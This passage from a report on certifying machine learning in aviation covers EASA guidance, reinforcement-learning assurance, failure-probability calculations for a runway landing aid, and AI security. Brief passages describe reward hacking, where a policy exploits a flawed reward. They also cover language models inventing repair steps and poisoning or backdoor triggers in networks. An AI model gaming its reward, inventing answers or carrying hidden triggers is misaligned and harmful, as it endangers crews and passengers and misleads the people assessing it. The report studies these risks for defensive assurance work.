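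| Large language model | Very large amounts of text, often unknown to the buyer | Performance on the actual task; limits on the output | A maintenance assistant invents a repair step |

The compressed table shows how strong the evidence can be. Christensen and colleagues tried networks of many shapes and got the best balance of size and accuracy from three to five hidden layers with roughly 50 to 100 nodes each. These networks reproduced at least 97% of the table. Because the remaining entries could include advice to turn the wrong way, the researchers ran the network on every entry and stored the ones it got wrong in a small second table called a Safety Net. In use, a checking program looks in the Safety Net first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there. The combination matches the original table at every entry and is almost a thousand times smaller for the turning system and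 more than ten times smaller for the vertical one.

The "100% correct" guarantee holds only at the points on the table's grid, and real aircraft are nearly always between those points. Both aircraft in the turning system fly at a constant 200 feet per second, and the full ACAS X specifications cover up to ten thousand times as many states. "Correct" also means only that the network's output matches the table. If the model behind the table has pilots reacting too quickly, the network will reproduce that error.

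Even so, few developers of neural networks have a complete list of correct outputs. The landing aid has no such list, because nobody can photograph every approach in every light. Both networks learned by supervised learning, but an assessor can check the landing aid only on a sample, while the other network can be checked against every entry in its specification. This difference may matter more than the one between supervised and reinforcement learning.

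### Rewards and simulators

A reinforcement-learning agent's actions can't be checked against correct answers unless someone has already solved the problem by other means. Judging each action on its own is also hard, because a gentle left turn may look harmless but leave the pilot with no safe option twenty seconds later. Imrie and colleagues therefore want engineers to analyse sequences of steps. They also note that the requirements for the agent overlap with those for the whole system, and that the overlap grows as the agent controls more.

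AMLAS assesses datasets for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Imrie and colleagues applied the same four properties to the simulator, because the agent gets its experience there. The simulator must reproduce real motion, cover the operating environment and supply inputs like those from the real sensors. The training must take the agent through enough different situations. Instead of datasets, the developers produce a plan for training and another for their own tests. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers may not see while they work.

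The researchers tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, while limiting its time in unsafe zones and avoiding an obstacle. The tests also included 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 random trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
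|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps in a mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions that ended in a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two of the three requirements in the targeted ones, so the researchers advised going back to the training and test plans. The shortfall in missions completed is weak evidence, because a vehicle with a true success rate of 60% would do this badly in 250 trials about a quarter of the time. The extra time in unsafe zones is more worrying. The pass in the general tests is also uncertain, because the requirement sets a maximum number of steps for a mission, while the test result is an average. An average of 15.9 steps could include many missions well above 20.

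The reward needs the same scrutiny as any other specification. In the formula Imrie and colleagues print, the vehicle's reward is its progress minus a cost, and the cost of a collision is minus ten. Subtracting minus ten adds ten, so the formula rewards the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. This must be a misprint, given how the vehicle behaved, but the same error in the training code would have trained the vehicle to seek out obstacles.

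A reward can also encourage the wrong behaviour even when it contains no slips. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse because nothing in the reward discourages it, which endangers the goods it carries. Any list of hazards for a delivery vehicle would include damage to the cargo, however the vehicle was built. But an analyst would probably think of constant reversing as a cause only after asking how the agent learned.

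EASA's assumption is weakest here. A safety assessment lists harms and then identifies how they could occur, and the second step depends on the learning technique. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts a hazard analysis method to reinforcement learning. The method is based on Leveson's view of safety as a property of the whole system, and the need to adapt it suggests that the training method affects hazard analysis.

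Other work concentrates on the evidence. Sherifi (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace*, passes on a scheme of four checks:

- The agent respects set safety properties while it explores.
- It still respects them when it uses the policy it has learned.
- The model of the environment is accurate enough.
- The total reward in real use stays within a set margin of the total in training.

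For collision avoidance, the accuracy of the environment would deserve the most attention. An agent trained only on simulated aircraft that fly straight has not learned how to respond when a pilot turns. The fourth check can be falsely reassuring, because a policy that exploits a badly designed reward may earn as much reward in the real world as in simulation.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) proposes a framework for developing and validating cyber-physical systems that use reinforcement learning, and demonstrates it on three applications for small drones. Like the York vehicle, these drones are very different from an airliner. The demonstrations make it plausible that developers can assemble a safety argument for reinforcement learning, but they don't show that the argument would be strong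 enough for a function on which many lives depend.

### Limits that depend on the learning type

EASA's limits on what it will accept vary with the type of learning. For airborne equipment, it expresses assurance levels as letters. Level A usually corresponds to failures with Catastrophic effects, and level D to those with Minor effects.

| Type of learning | What EASA will initially accept under Issue 02 |
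|---|---|
| Supervised | AI constituents with no items at level A or B |
| Unsupervised | AI constituents with items at level D |
| Reinforcement | Outside the scope of the guidance |
| Any type that continues in service | Outside the scope of the guidance |

Matching limits apply to air traffic software. EASA attributes the limit on supervised learning to a lack of operating experience with its guidance and a lack of accepted methods for showing compliance at the highest levels. Some of those methods, including the ones for bounding a model's error on new data, are even less mature for unsupervised learning.

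Issue 02 excludes reinforcement learning one page before it states that the trustworthiness analysis applies to it. The two statements are barely compatible. The maker of a reinforcement-learning policy could describe the system, list its hazards and assess their severity. The maker would then need to show that the policy is good enough for that severity, but Issue 02 has no learning assurance objectives for doing so.

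A critic could say that this leaves the claim of independence with little substance. An assessor's judgement rests on evidence, and that evidence depends on how the model learned. EASA itself came close to saying this in its 2026 conference paper, where it warned that a machine-learning model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

The critic is right about the judgement, but the claim still holds for the earlier step of assessing how bad a wrong turn would be. The training method doesn't affect that, though it does affect how confident anyone can be that the system won't advise such a turn. Christensen and colleagues consider that wrong advice could be catastrophic, which would probably put a real collision avoidance system at level A or B. On that reading, the lookup table could go through the ordinary rules for aircraft software, while Issue 02 would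 rule out the neural network, apparently even with a Safety Net attached. It would be consistent to reach different answers for the two systems even though they have the same hazards.

EASA's use of learning type to set its limits is harder to defend, because learning type is only a rough guide to how well anyone can check a model. A network whose correct output is known for every input falls under the same limit as one that reads camera images. In principle, a frozen reinforcement-learning policy small enough for engineers to test in every state could have better evidence behind it than either network. A limit based on the quality of the available specification would fit these cases better, although it would be harder to write down and easier to dispute. EASA calls its limits initial and expects to revisit them, which makes their roughness easier to accept.

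### Learning that continues in service

Using reinforcement learning and letting a system learn in service are separate choices, though people sometimes treat them as the same thing. An agent can do all its learning in a simulator and then fly with frozen parameters, and a supervised model could in principle keep adjusting as new labelled data arrive.

Reinforcement learning in service carries a special danger because the agent learns by trying things. Sherifi points out that an agent that keeps exploring may take random, unsafe actions with people on board. In collision avoidance, it might occasionally advise an unusual turn to learn its effect.

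Continued learning would undermine the assessment even if every trial were harmless, because the evidence is about the version that the authority approved, and the system would gradually change in service. If each aircraft learned from its own flights, policies would diverge across the fleet, and two aircraft on a collision course might follow policies that nobody had tested together.

EASA's 2025 proposal for binding rules still excludes continuous and online learning. In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that it does not permit either in certified environments "at this stage". Developers can retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change, while in-service monitoring checks for declining performance.

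A frozen model can't adapt when the traffic around it changes, for instance because far more drones are flying, and every correction has to wait for retraining and a formal change. But aircraft can still record data for the developer to use, so freezing the model mainly delays improvements. That seems a minor drawback for a function where learning one wrong behavior could cause a collision.

### Symbolic AI and language models in Proposed Issue 03

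Proposed Issue 03 completes EASA's planned technical scope and extends the reasoning behind learning assurance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, assurance still depends on whether the material that shapes the system is correct, complete and representative, but that material may now be training data, scenarios or a knowledge base. Imrie and colleagues similarly applied the old tests for datasets to a simulator.

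Symbolic AI has its own counterpart to learning assurance. Although engineers can read the system's explicit rules, it needs one because the reasoning engine combines those rules into conclusions that nobody wrote down. For example, a rule to turn right for an aircraft ahead and a rule never to turn towards an aircraft on the right are both sensible, but a pilot with traffic in both places needs to know which rule takes priority. An assessor can read every rule in the knowledge base and still miss this conflict.

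The draft also allows off-the-shelf models such as large language models, provided that the criticality of their function is strictly limited and their performance is carefully evaluated. Acceptance therefore still depends on the technique. Binding rules are less developed. The 2025 proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI will follow.

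A common analysis fits language models less well than it fits reinforcement learning. Developers usually combine several kinds of learning to build a language model, so it doesn't belong to a single type. A company that buys such a model often can't find out what text it was trained on, so the company can't show that the training data covered the task. It has to rely on testing the finished product.

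A language model's output is also harder to analyse, because the model can produce any sentence. The turning system can give only five pieces of advice, so engineers can list every way for it to be wrong. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in the Halldale article that AI systems may offer made-up solutions without telling the user.

The argument for a common analysis depends on knowing the function before choosing the technique, but users may use a general-purpose model for functions that nobody assessed. An EASA conference agenda (2025) lists a Lufthansa Group investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model. If mechanics could ask such an assistant anything, some would presumably ask whether an aircraft was fit to fly, even if its makers had only meant it to help find faults. If the makers restricted it to showing passages from the approved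 manual, its hazards would be close to those of an ordinary search tool, and the main one would be showing the wrong passage.

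## How safety risk is assessed

In a safety assessment, the applicant works out how the system could fail, how bad each failure would be and how rare it therefore has to be. The applicant must then produce evidence that the system meets those limits. Engineers have done this for conventional aircraft equipment for decades. A neural network is harder to assess this way because its developers expect some wrong answers even if they build it without mistakes.

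### Rarer as the effect gets worse

In *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular for large aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts figures on the rule that worse failures must be rarer.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Expected occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000); no calculation required | One or more times in the life of each aeroplane |
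| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | Several times across a number of aeroplanes |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to work reliably; serious or fatal injuries to a few other people | About 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) | A few times in the life of all aeroplanes of the type |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | Never in the life of all aeroplanes of the type |

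An applicant normally finds the average by dividing the probability of the failure during a flight of typical length by that length in hours. The limits are orders of magnitude, and the FAA may accept a result up to twice the limit for a Major condition, or three times the limit for a worse one.

Regulators derived the Catastrophic limit from an overall target of no more than one catastrophic accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them. Small aircraft, including those that would carry the runway landing aid, come under separate guidance, so these figures are only a point of comparison for the aid.

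No single failure may cause a Catastrophic condition, however low its probability. The FAA counts several failures as one if the applicant can't show that they are independent. If the same water leak could short-circuit two flight computers, their failures would therefore count as one.

### Why ordinary software gets no failure probability

A pump can fail from wear, and records from thousands of pumps show roughly how often this happens. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in it causes the same error whenever the same circumstances arise. According to EASA, the usual practice in aviation is to treat only hardware as subject to random failure and not to quantify the reliability of software.

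Engineers rely on development assurance instead, which means planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code. The worse the effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be. The FAA accepts this approach because complex systems have too many possible states to test them all. The probability calculation covers only the computer hardware and the reliability of the inputs.

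In effect, the calculation assumes that the software is perfect. Engineers know that it isn't, so they also treat development errors as a possible common cause of several failures and design the system to withstand such errors, for example by having two different programs perform the same function.

A frozen neural network is software too, and it normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. But nobody has specified the correct output for every possible image, and careful development doesn't remove all of the network's errors. If a network misplaces the runway in 0.8% of test images, an assessor can hardly ignore that figure when calculating risk. The figure is hard to use as a failure rate, though, because it counts errors per image rather than per hour and depends on which images the testers chose.

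Fenn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for machine-learning components. They noted one claim to have done so for a safety-critical aviation application, in a 2020 study by EASA and Daedalean, whose authors had not published the explanation of their method. The runway example is partly based on that study.

Under EASA's standard, an AI-based system should be at least as safe as an equivalent conventional one. Uncertainty about the figures does not justify relaxing this standard, because failure data for conventional components are often imprecise too, and applicants must already make conservative allowances for that.

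### Assessing the landing aid under SA-01

Under objective SA-01 in Issue 02, the applicant carries out a safety assessment of every AI-based system or subsystem and addresses any issues that machine learning introduces.

Safety risk assessment starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which the applicant considers what would happen if each function stopped or gave wrong results. For the landing aid, an obvious loss of guidance on a clear day is probably a Minor condition. EASA assumes a severity of up to Hazardous for guidance that is wrong but looks valid. This seems reasonable, because the pilot may follow the guidance until little time is left to correct the error. The same error would be worse in fog, but the concept of operations excludes fog.

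The severity of a failure condition determines the assurance level, which the applicant allocates to the AI constituent. A Hazardous condition ordinarily requires level B, which EASA does not yet accept inside an AI constituent. A separate monitor might avoid this problem. Fenn and colleagues suggest, for example, a monitor at level A and the AI at level C. EASA lets the applicant assign different levels to different AI constituents, but not reduce the level of individual items within a constituent.

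The applicant also has to choose metrics for the AI constituent's performance. For a network that locates runway corners in images, the share of images in which the guidance would be wrong by more than a set angle is more useful for a safety assessment than the distance in pixels between the predicted and true corners, which developers might use. An error of ten pixels is serious when the runway looks small in the distance but minor when it fills the image.

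Even a better metric for the network may be a poor predictor of how the whole system behaves. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) examines TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images so that a controller can steer it. In some positions, the network's error was large enough to count as unsafe, yet the aircraft remained safe, apparently because the planning software handled the error. In others, the network misidentified runway markings as the centreline and the whole system failed. Counting large errors would therefore be a misleading way to measure the danger.

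Fenn and colleagues suggest identifying failure modes with guidewords from a method for analysing software hazards. The illustrative entries in the table apply these guidewords to the runway network.

| Guideword | Possible failure | Possible means of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The network finds no runway although one is in view | The output is missing |
| Commission | It finds a runway where there is only a straight road | A map of the airport |
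| Early or late | The corners are out of step with the aircraft's movement | Time stamps |
| Value | The corners are in the wrong place | Uncertainty estimate, earlier frames or another sensor |

Fenn and colleagues expect that AI may need additional guidewords. One candidate is a wrong answer with a low uncertainty estimate, since a monitor that relies on that estimate would accept the wrong answer.

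### Unfamiliar images and two kinds of uncertainty

A network's test results apply only to conditions like those in the test. EASA therefore wants the applicant to detect inputs outside the intended conditions and plan how to respond, depending on which boundary the input has crossed.

Low sun on a clear day might make an image too bright for the network's operational design domain while the flight remains within the complete system's operational domain. The AI constituent should then keep working by other means, for instance by adjusting the exposure or briefly following the runway's previous position. If the aircraft flies into fog, it has left the operational domain, and the system can't perform its function. The system should detect this, alert the pilot and switch off the guidance. The pilot needs a procedure to follow when this happens.

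Detecting unfamiliar input is fairly easy when the input consists of a few numbers, because software can check each against a range. A camera image contains far too many values for this. EASA suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator, which is meant to recognise images unlike the training data. The discriminator can make mistakes, so the safety assessment should account for the images it misses.

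The applicant must also list the sources of uncertainty and sort them into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example when the training set has no pictures of wet runways. Developers can reduce it by collecting the missing data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as camera noise or small differences in where people marked the runway corners, and some of it will always remain.

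Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty overlap in practice, because a better camera reduces noise and more careful marking reduces label errors. The distinction still matters because, under EASA's approach, the applicant reduces aleatory uncertainty as far as practicable and assesses its effect on the system, while learning assurance deals with epistemic uncertainty. A condition that nobody thought to photograph could therefore be missing from both the test data and the calculated failure probability.

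### Nine steps from model error to system failure

EASA gives a nine-step example of how an applicant could link a model's errors to safety requirements. The right-hand column uses figures from the invented calculation below.

| Step | What the applicant does | Landing aid (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes the model's inputs and outputs and the conventional processing around it | Cropped image in, four corners out; software calculates the deviations |
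| 2 | Establishes the failure modes | Corners missing, late or misplaced |
| 3 | Chooses metrics and provisional thresholds | Share of images that give an unacceptable deviation |
| 4 | Translates the metrics into a failure probability for the model | 0.8% of test images |
| 5 | Bounds the error on new data, where applicable, and sets margins | A margin of 0.59 percentage points |
| 6 | Recalculates the probability with the margins | 1.39% of images |
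| 7 | Analyses how later processing changes the probability | Filtering removes isolated errors |
| 8 | Studies the cases with high errors and develops mitigations | No guidance when low sun is directly ahead |
| 9 | Derives the safety requirements | Limits on errors, on how long they last and on missed detections |

In step 5, the applicant must estimate the out-of-sample error, which is the average error on data the model has not seen. One approach takes the error on the training data and adds a bound on the generalisation gap (the difference between the two errors), derived from the model's complexity. The other uses results on data the developers set aside. If the resulting margin is too large to be useful, the applicant can constrain the training to get a tighter bound or change the system's design.

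Step 7 can make a large difference because a conventional tracker can ignore one bad detection among many good ones. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a similar landing system with such a tracker. How much the tracker helps depends on whether bad detections arrive singly or in groups.

### An invented calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer finishes a runway network and tests it on 100,000 independent images that represent real approaches. The network misplaces the runway in 0.8% of them. Its true error rate could be higher, because the sample might happen to be easy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how much higher:

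true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*))

Here *n* is the number of images, and δ is the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the limit is wrong. If the developer sets δ at 0.001, ln(1/δ) is about 6.91. Dividing this by 200,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0059, or 0.59 percentage points. The developer can then be 99.9% confident that the true error is at most about 1.39%.

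The inequality gives a conservative limit because it has to hold for any error rate. An exact calculation for 800 errors in 100,000 images would give a limit of about 0.89%. The rest of the example uses the inequality's limit of 1.39%.

Filtering removes isolated errors, so the guidance goes wrong only if the network misplaces the runway in three frames in a row. If errors in different frames are independent, the probability of this happening in any given three consecutive frames is 0.0139³, or about 2.7 in a million.

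Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If glare causes an error in one frame, it will probably still be there in the next. If 10% of errors persist across all three frames, the probability of an error in all three is at least 0.1 × 0.0139, or about 1.4 in a thousand. That is about 500 times higher than if the errors were independent, even though the network's accuracy on individual images is the same.

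Neither result is a rate per flight hour. To convert them, the applicant would need to know:

- how many frames the system processes in a second and how long it shows guidance on a typical flight
- how long a run of errors lasts once it has begun
- how often the monitors miss the problem
- how often the pilot fails to notice it in time
- how often real flights meet the conditions in the test images

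In a further invented example, the camera supplies ten frames a second and each one-hour flight includes a two-minute approach, which gives about 1,200 overlapping groups of three frames per flight. If errors are independent, about one flight in 300 would include a group in which all three frames are wrong. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the monitors and the pilot together would have to catch all but about one in 30,000 of these cases.

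When errors persist, failures come in spells. If each spell lasted ten seconds, there would be about one spell per 60 flights, and the rest of the system could miss only about one spell in 170,000. These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because a briefly misplaced runway wouldn't always endanger the aircraft. But a ten-second error is much more dangerous than one that lasts three frames.

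Testing on more images only slowly lowers the error rate that an applicant can demonstrate. Even if the network made no errors on 100,000 images, an exact calculation at the same confidence would only show that its error rate was below about 7 in 100,000. An applicant can't realistically demonstrate a Hazardous-level target by counting errors in images, so most of the protection has to come from the rest of the system.

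### Where the calculation can mislead

EASA warns that the error rates in its method are averages. Suppose 2% of images are taken with low sun ahead. A network with an average error of 0.8% might be wrong in about 20% of those images and 0.4% of the rest, so the average would be almost useless to a pilot landing into the sunset.

A network's errors tend to cluster in particular conditions, which the same pilot may meet every evening, while the timing of a worn component's failure usually has little to do with the view from the cockpit. An applicant could still argue that an average should be acceptable for a network, since the aviation targets are averages too. Step 8 is meant to deal with the clustering, and it probably deserves as much attention as the bound.

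Developers can also use simulation to find the conditions in which a system fails. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) tests a runway detector on synthetic images from a flight simulator, with approach angles from 1 to 7 degrees and distances from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Flight records could show how often aircraft actually meet each combination, which would make the estimated failure probability more realistic. But the study counts only missed runways as failures. For the landing aid, detecting a runway in the wrong place is more dangerous than missing it, and a low rate of missed runways wouldn't rule out that error.

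Test images are seldom independent either. The 100,000 images in the example might come from 500 approaches, with 200 frames from each. If the approaches are independent but the frames within them are not, a safe calculation uses 500 as the sample size, because extra frames from the same approach add hardly any evidence. The margin then rises from 0.59 to about 8.3 percentage points, and the limit on the error from 1.39% to about 9.1%.

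Correlated errors can also undermine redundancy. If two networks learned from the same pictures, the same glare may mislead both, so neither would reveal the other's mistake. EASA wants the applicant to verify that duplicated parts achieve the expected improvement, for instance by checking that their errors are uncorrelated. Two different architectures would not be enough evidence of this.

EASA acknowledges that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is challenging and needs more research. It commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), on some of the missing methods. In *MLEAP* (2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of damage to aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones.

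Galibert and colleagues found that generalisation bounds could be precise for networks of moderate size, but the computed bounds were inconclusive for deep networks. This is a serious limitation for the landing aid, since networks that interpret camera images are usually deep. A test on fresh images, as in the invented example, gives a bound that doesn't depend on the network's size. Both kinds of bound depend on the quality of the data.

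The data was also hard to assess, because none of the methods they tried clearly and separately measured whether a dataset was complete or representative, and all needed expert interpretation. They recommend adding statistical tests, simulations of different scenarios and detailed error analysis. They also found a large gap between the usual machine-learning metrics and what industry needs to know. An accuracy of 95%, for example, does not show how the other 5% of cases are distributed.

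MLEAP therefore supports parts of EASA's nine-step route but leaves a gap between image errors and failures per flight hour. The calculation is still worth doing because it requires the applicant to state assumptions that others can test, such as the independence of successive frames. However, the final figure does not deserve the same confidence as a failure rate based on years of hardware records.

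### Hazards without a failure

A system can also cause harm when every part works as its designers intended. For road vehicles, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by a function's inadequate specification or performance, or by foreseeable misuse. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults.

An engineer looking only for broken parts could have missed the gap in Uber's software that contributed to the Tempe crash. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a design weakness leads to a hazard. They try to make known dangerous scenarios safer and to discover unknown ones through analysis and testing.

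For the landing aid, a triggering condition might be a taxiway that looks like a runway when wet. The system could confuse the two even if the camera worked perfectly and the network had met its accuracy target. More reliable hardware would not help, but training the network on pictures of wet taxiways or checking its output against the airport map might.

Newer standards deal with AI more directly. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles. It also lists ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on machine learning due at the end of 2026.

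System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's hazard analysis method, examines how a system's processes are controlled. The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. Next, the analyst identifies how control actions could be unsafe if a controller omits them, takes them in the wrong situation, times them badly or continues them for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these cases could happen.

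A pilot using the landing aid controls the aircraft and receives feedback from the display and the view outside. Steering towards the displayed runway is normally safe, but unsafe if the tracker has switched to a parallel runway. The analysis could lead to a requirement that the display identify the runway and remove its guidance if the tracked runway changes.

STPA produces no probabilities, so an applicant can't use it alone to show that a Hazardous condition is rare enough. But it can identify events that the probability calculation would otherwise leave out. The FAA already treats a mistake in the requirements as a development error and expects applicants to consider such errors. STPA and ISO 21448 give engineers a more systematic way to find them.

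### Checking the assumptions in service

Some of the assumptions can only be tested properly once aircraft are flying with the system. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies the data to record for this purpose. The data should reveal incidents, declining performance and changes in operating conditions, and the applicant has to protect them against corruption. For the landing aid, useful records might include image brightness, the number of rejected frames, and any large differences between the displayed guidance and a precise satellite position.

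Under SA-03, the applicant sets the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods before approval. For example, the applicant might plan to investigate if the share of rejected frames in any three months is twice what it was in testing. Setting these criteria early makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient trend later. For aircraft equipment, EASA suggests an approach based on certification maintenance requirements, scheduled checks that form part of the aircraft's approval.

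EASA also expects applicants to update the original safety assessment with data from service. This could correct a poor estimate of how often low sun occurs or how long errors persist. Existing rules require aircraft manufacturers to investigate possible unsafe conditions, and EASA can order corrective action. The two objectives add information that a conventional failure report might not contain, because a network can give a wrong answer without any part reporting a fault.

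Service data can't confirm the strictest targets quickly. A fleet of 1,000 small aircraft that each fly 200 hours a year would accumulate 200,000 flight hours annually. A failure that occurred as often as the Hazardous limit allows would appear about once in 50 years. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, it would appear only about twice a year, and a pilot might correct it both times without reporting it. Near misses and small, frequent errors are therefore better early warnings than accidents.

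To measure the system's accuracy in flight, the developer also needs the correct positions of the runway corners to compare with the recorded outputs. People have marked these corners for testing, but nobody marks them during a flight. The developer can get them from an independent reference, such as satellite positioning, or by having people label a sample of the recorded images. If that sample contains only images that the system rejected, it will miss the most dangerous errors, which are wrong outputs that looked valid.

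### Credit for making flying safer

A safety assessment traditionally counts the harm that new equipment could cause when it fails and gives no credit for accidents it might prevent. This can make certification too expensive and keep useful equipment out of small aircraft. Under EASA's *Net Safety Benefit* (2021), EASA may reduce a new system's required assurance level by one, for example from B to C, if the system clearly improves the safety of single-engine aeroplanes or small helicopters.

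The reduction leaves the severity of each failure condition and its probability target unchanged. The equipment must address a safety problem EASA has already identified, and it must not extend what the aircraft may do, for instance by allowing it to fly in cloud. EASA won't accept level D for a Catastrophic condition. An EASA board decides each case, because the agency considers assessing benefits somewhat subjective.

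Proposed Issue 03 would extend the idea to AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an AI-based system that demonstrably makes operations safer could receive a reduction of one assurance level. The draft excludes the most catastrophic failure conditions and sets a minimum level, and an EASA board would again decide. Issue 02, by contrast, doesn't allow reductions for items inside an AI constituent.

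There is a good case for giving an AI system some credit for the harm it prevents. If a landing aid prevents many bad approaches and occasionally causes one, refusing to install it could leave pilots worse off. EASA told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit, including improvements that conventional methods could not achieve.

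But the credit would reduce the required development rigour for a technology whose failure probability is hard to establish. The probability target would stay the same, but engineers may have only an uncertain estimate of a neural network's failure rate to check against it, rather than the well-founded rate they have for conventional hardware. The safety argument therefore has to rely more on the assurance work. The benefit may also shrink if pilots come to rely on the display and practise less without it. A cautious board would want evidence that ordinary pilots benefit in realistic use before granting the credit, and would withdraw it if service data did not confirm the benefit.

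## How security risk is assessed and tied to safety

The calculations in a safety assessment assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail. If low sun causes the runway network to make larger errors, someone who wanted to mislead a pilot would wait for low sun, and the network's average error would not reflect the danger. An attacker can also defeat two protections that would almost never fail together by accident, repeat a successful attack on every aircraft with the same network, and try another attack once the developer has fixed the weakness. Years without a successful attack are weak evidence of security, because they may only mean that nobody has tried.

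### Difficulty in place of frequency

A security assessment rates the severity of the effect, as a safety assessment does, but uses the difficulty of the attack instead of the failure rate. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* sets out the steps for aircraft equipment. The landing aid entries in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Landing aid |
|---|---|
| Determine the security environment, including assumptions about outside organisations | The flying club locks its hangar; a contractor labels the images |
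| Identify the assets | Training images, network parameters, airport map, display output |
| Identify the attack paths | Software updates, the maintenance port, the contractor's computers, the camera's view |
| Assess the safety consequences | Misleading guidance (up to Hazardous); loss of guidance (probably Minor) |
| Evaluate the level of threat, given existing protections | Tampering with an update requires the developer's signing key |
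| Decide whether the combination of severity and difficulty is acceptable | A severe effect is acceptable only if the attack is very hard |

According to EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18*, the applicant has to justify any conclusion that the risk is acceptable and explain how it will stay acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the applicant analyses further protections.

The difficulty of an attack depends on the access, skill, equipment and time the attacker needs, and on how exposed the system is. A landing aid that takes updates only through a cable is less exposed than one that downloads them over the hangar's wireless network. But any landing aid's camera has to view the outside world, so anyone who can change what it sees may be able to attack the system.

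The *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Guide* (2023) from CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers, observes that threat assessment is replacing probability in some industries. There is no limit for attack difficulty equivalent to one failure in 10 million flight hours, and two competent assessors could rate the same attack differently. Difficulty is also a poor guide to likelihood, since many easy attacks never happen because nobody gains from them, and a hostile state might attempt a very hard one. But estimating frequency would require the applicant to guess attackers' intentions, whereas engineers can at least test how hard an attack is and make it harder.

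### Attacks on the model and its data

Under objective IS-01, the applicant identifies security risks to the system and its datasets that could affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. EASA names evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, and says an oracle attack can lead to model extraction.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Where it occurs in the life cycle | Possible effect on the landing aid |
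|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alters data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants | Data collection, labelling, training and retraining | The network misplaces the runway at one airport and works everywhere else |
| Oracle attack (probing) | Gives the model chosen inputs and studies the outputs | Whenever the attacker has access to a working copy | The attacker learns which images the network handles badly |
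| Model extraction | Uses the outputs to build an imitation of the model | After probing | The attacker can prepare other attacks unobserved |
| Evasion | Makes small changes to an input that greatly change the output | Operation | The display guides the pilot to one side of the runway |

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), from a European standards body, lists backdoors as a separate type of attack. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. ETSI also treats upgrades as a stage with its own security problems. For the landing aid, each retraining gives an attacker another opportunity to poison the training data.

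Ordinary accuracy tests are poor protection against poisoning. A network poisoned to misbehave at one airport in a thousand would pass almost any test that didn't include that airport, and an attacker who knew the test set could choose an airport outside it.

IS-02 requires applicants to document how they will address the risks. EASA expects protections specific to machine learning on top of the usual ones, and refers applicants to a list in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2021 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Some of these protections overlap with learning assurance. For example, a record of where each runway image came from helps developers find both careless and malicious labeling.

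Under IS-03, the applicant uses analysis, security-oriented robustness testing and reviews to verify that the protections work. EASA suggests STRIP for detecting poisoning before a model enters service. STRIP blends other images into an input and checks whether the model's output stays unusually constant, which can reveal a trigger. It was designed for image classifiers, so the applicant would have to adapt it to a network that outputs the positions of runway corners. For evasion, EASA points to the adversarial tests already included in learning assurance.

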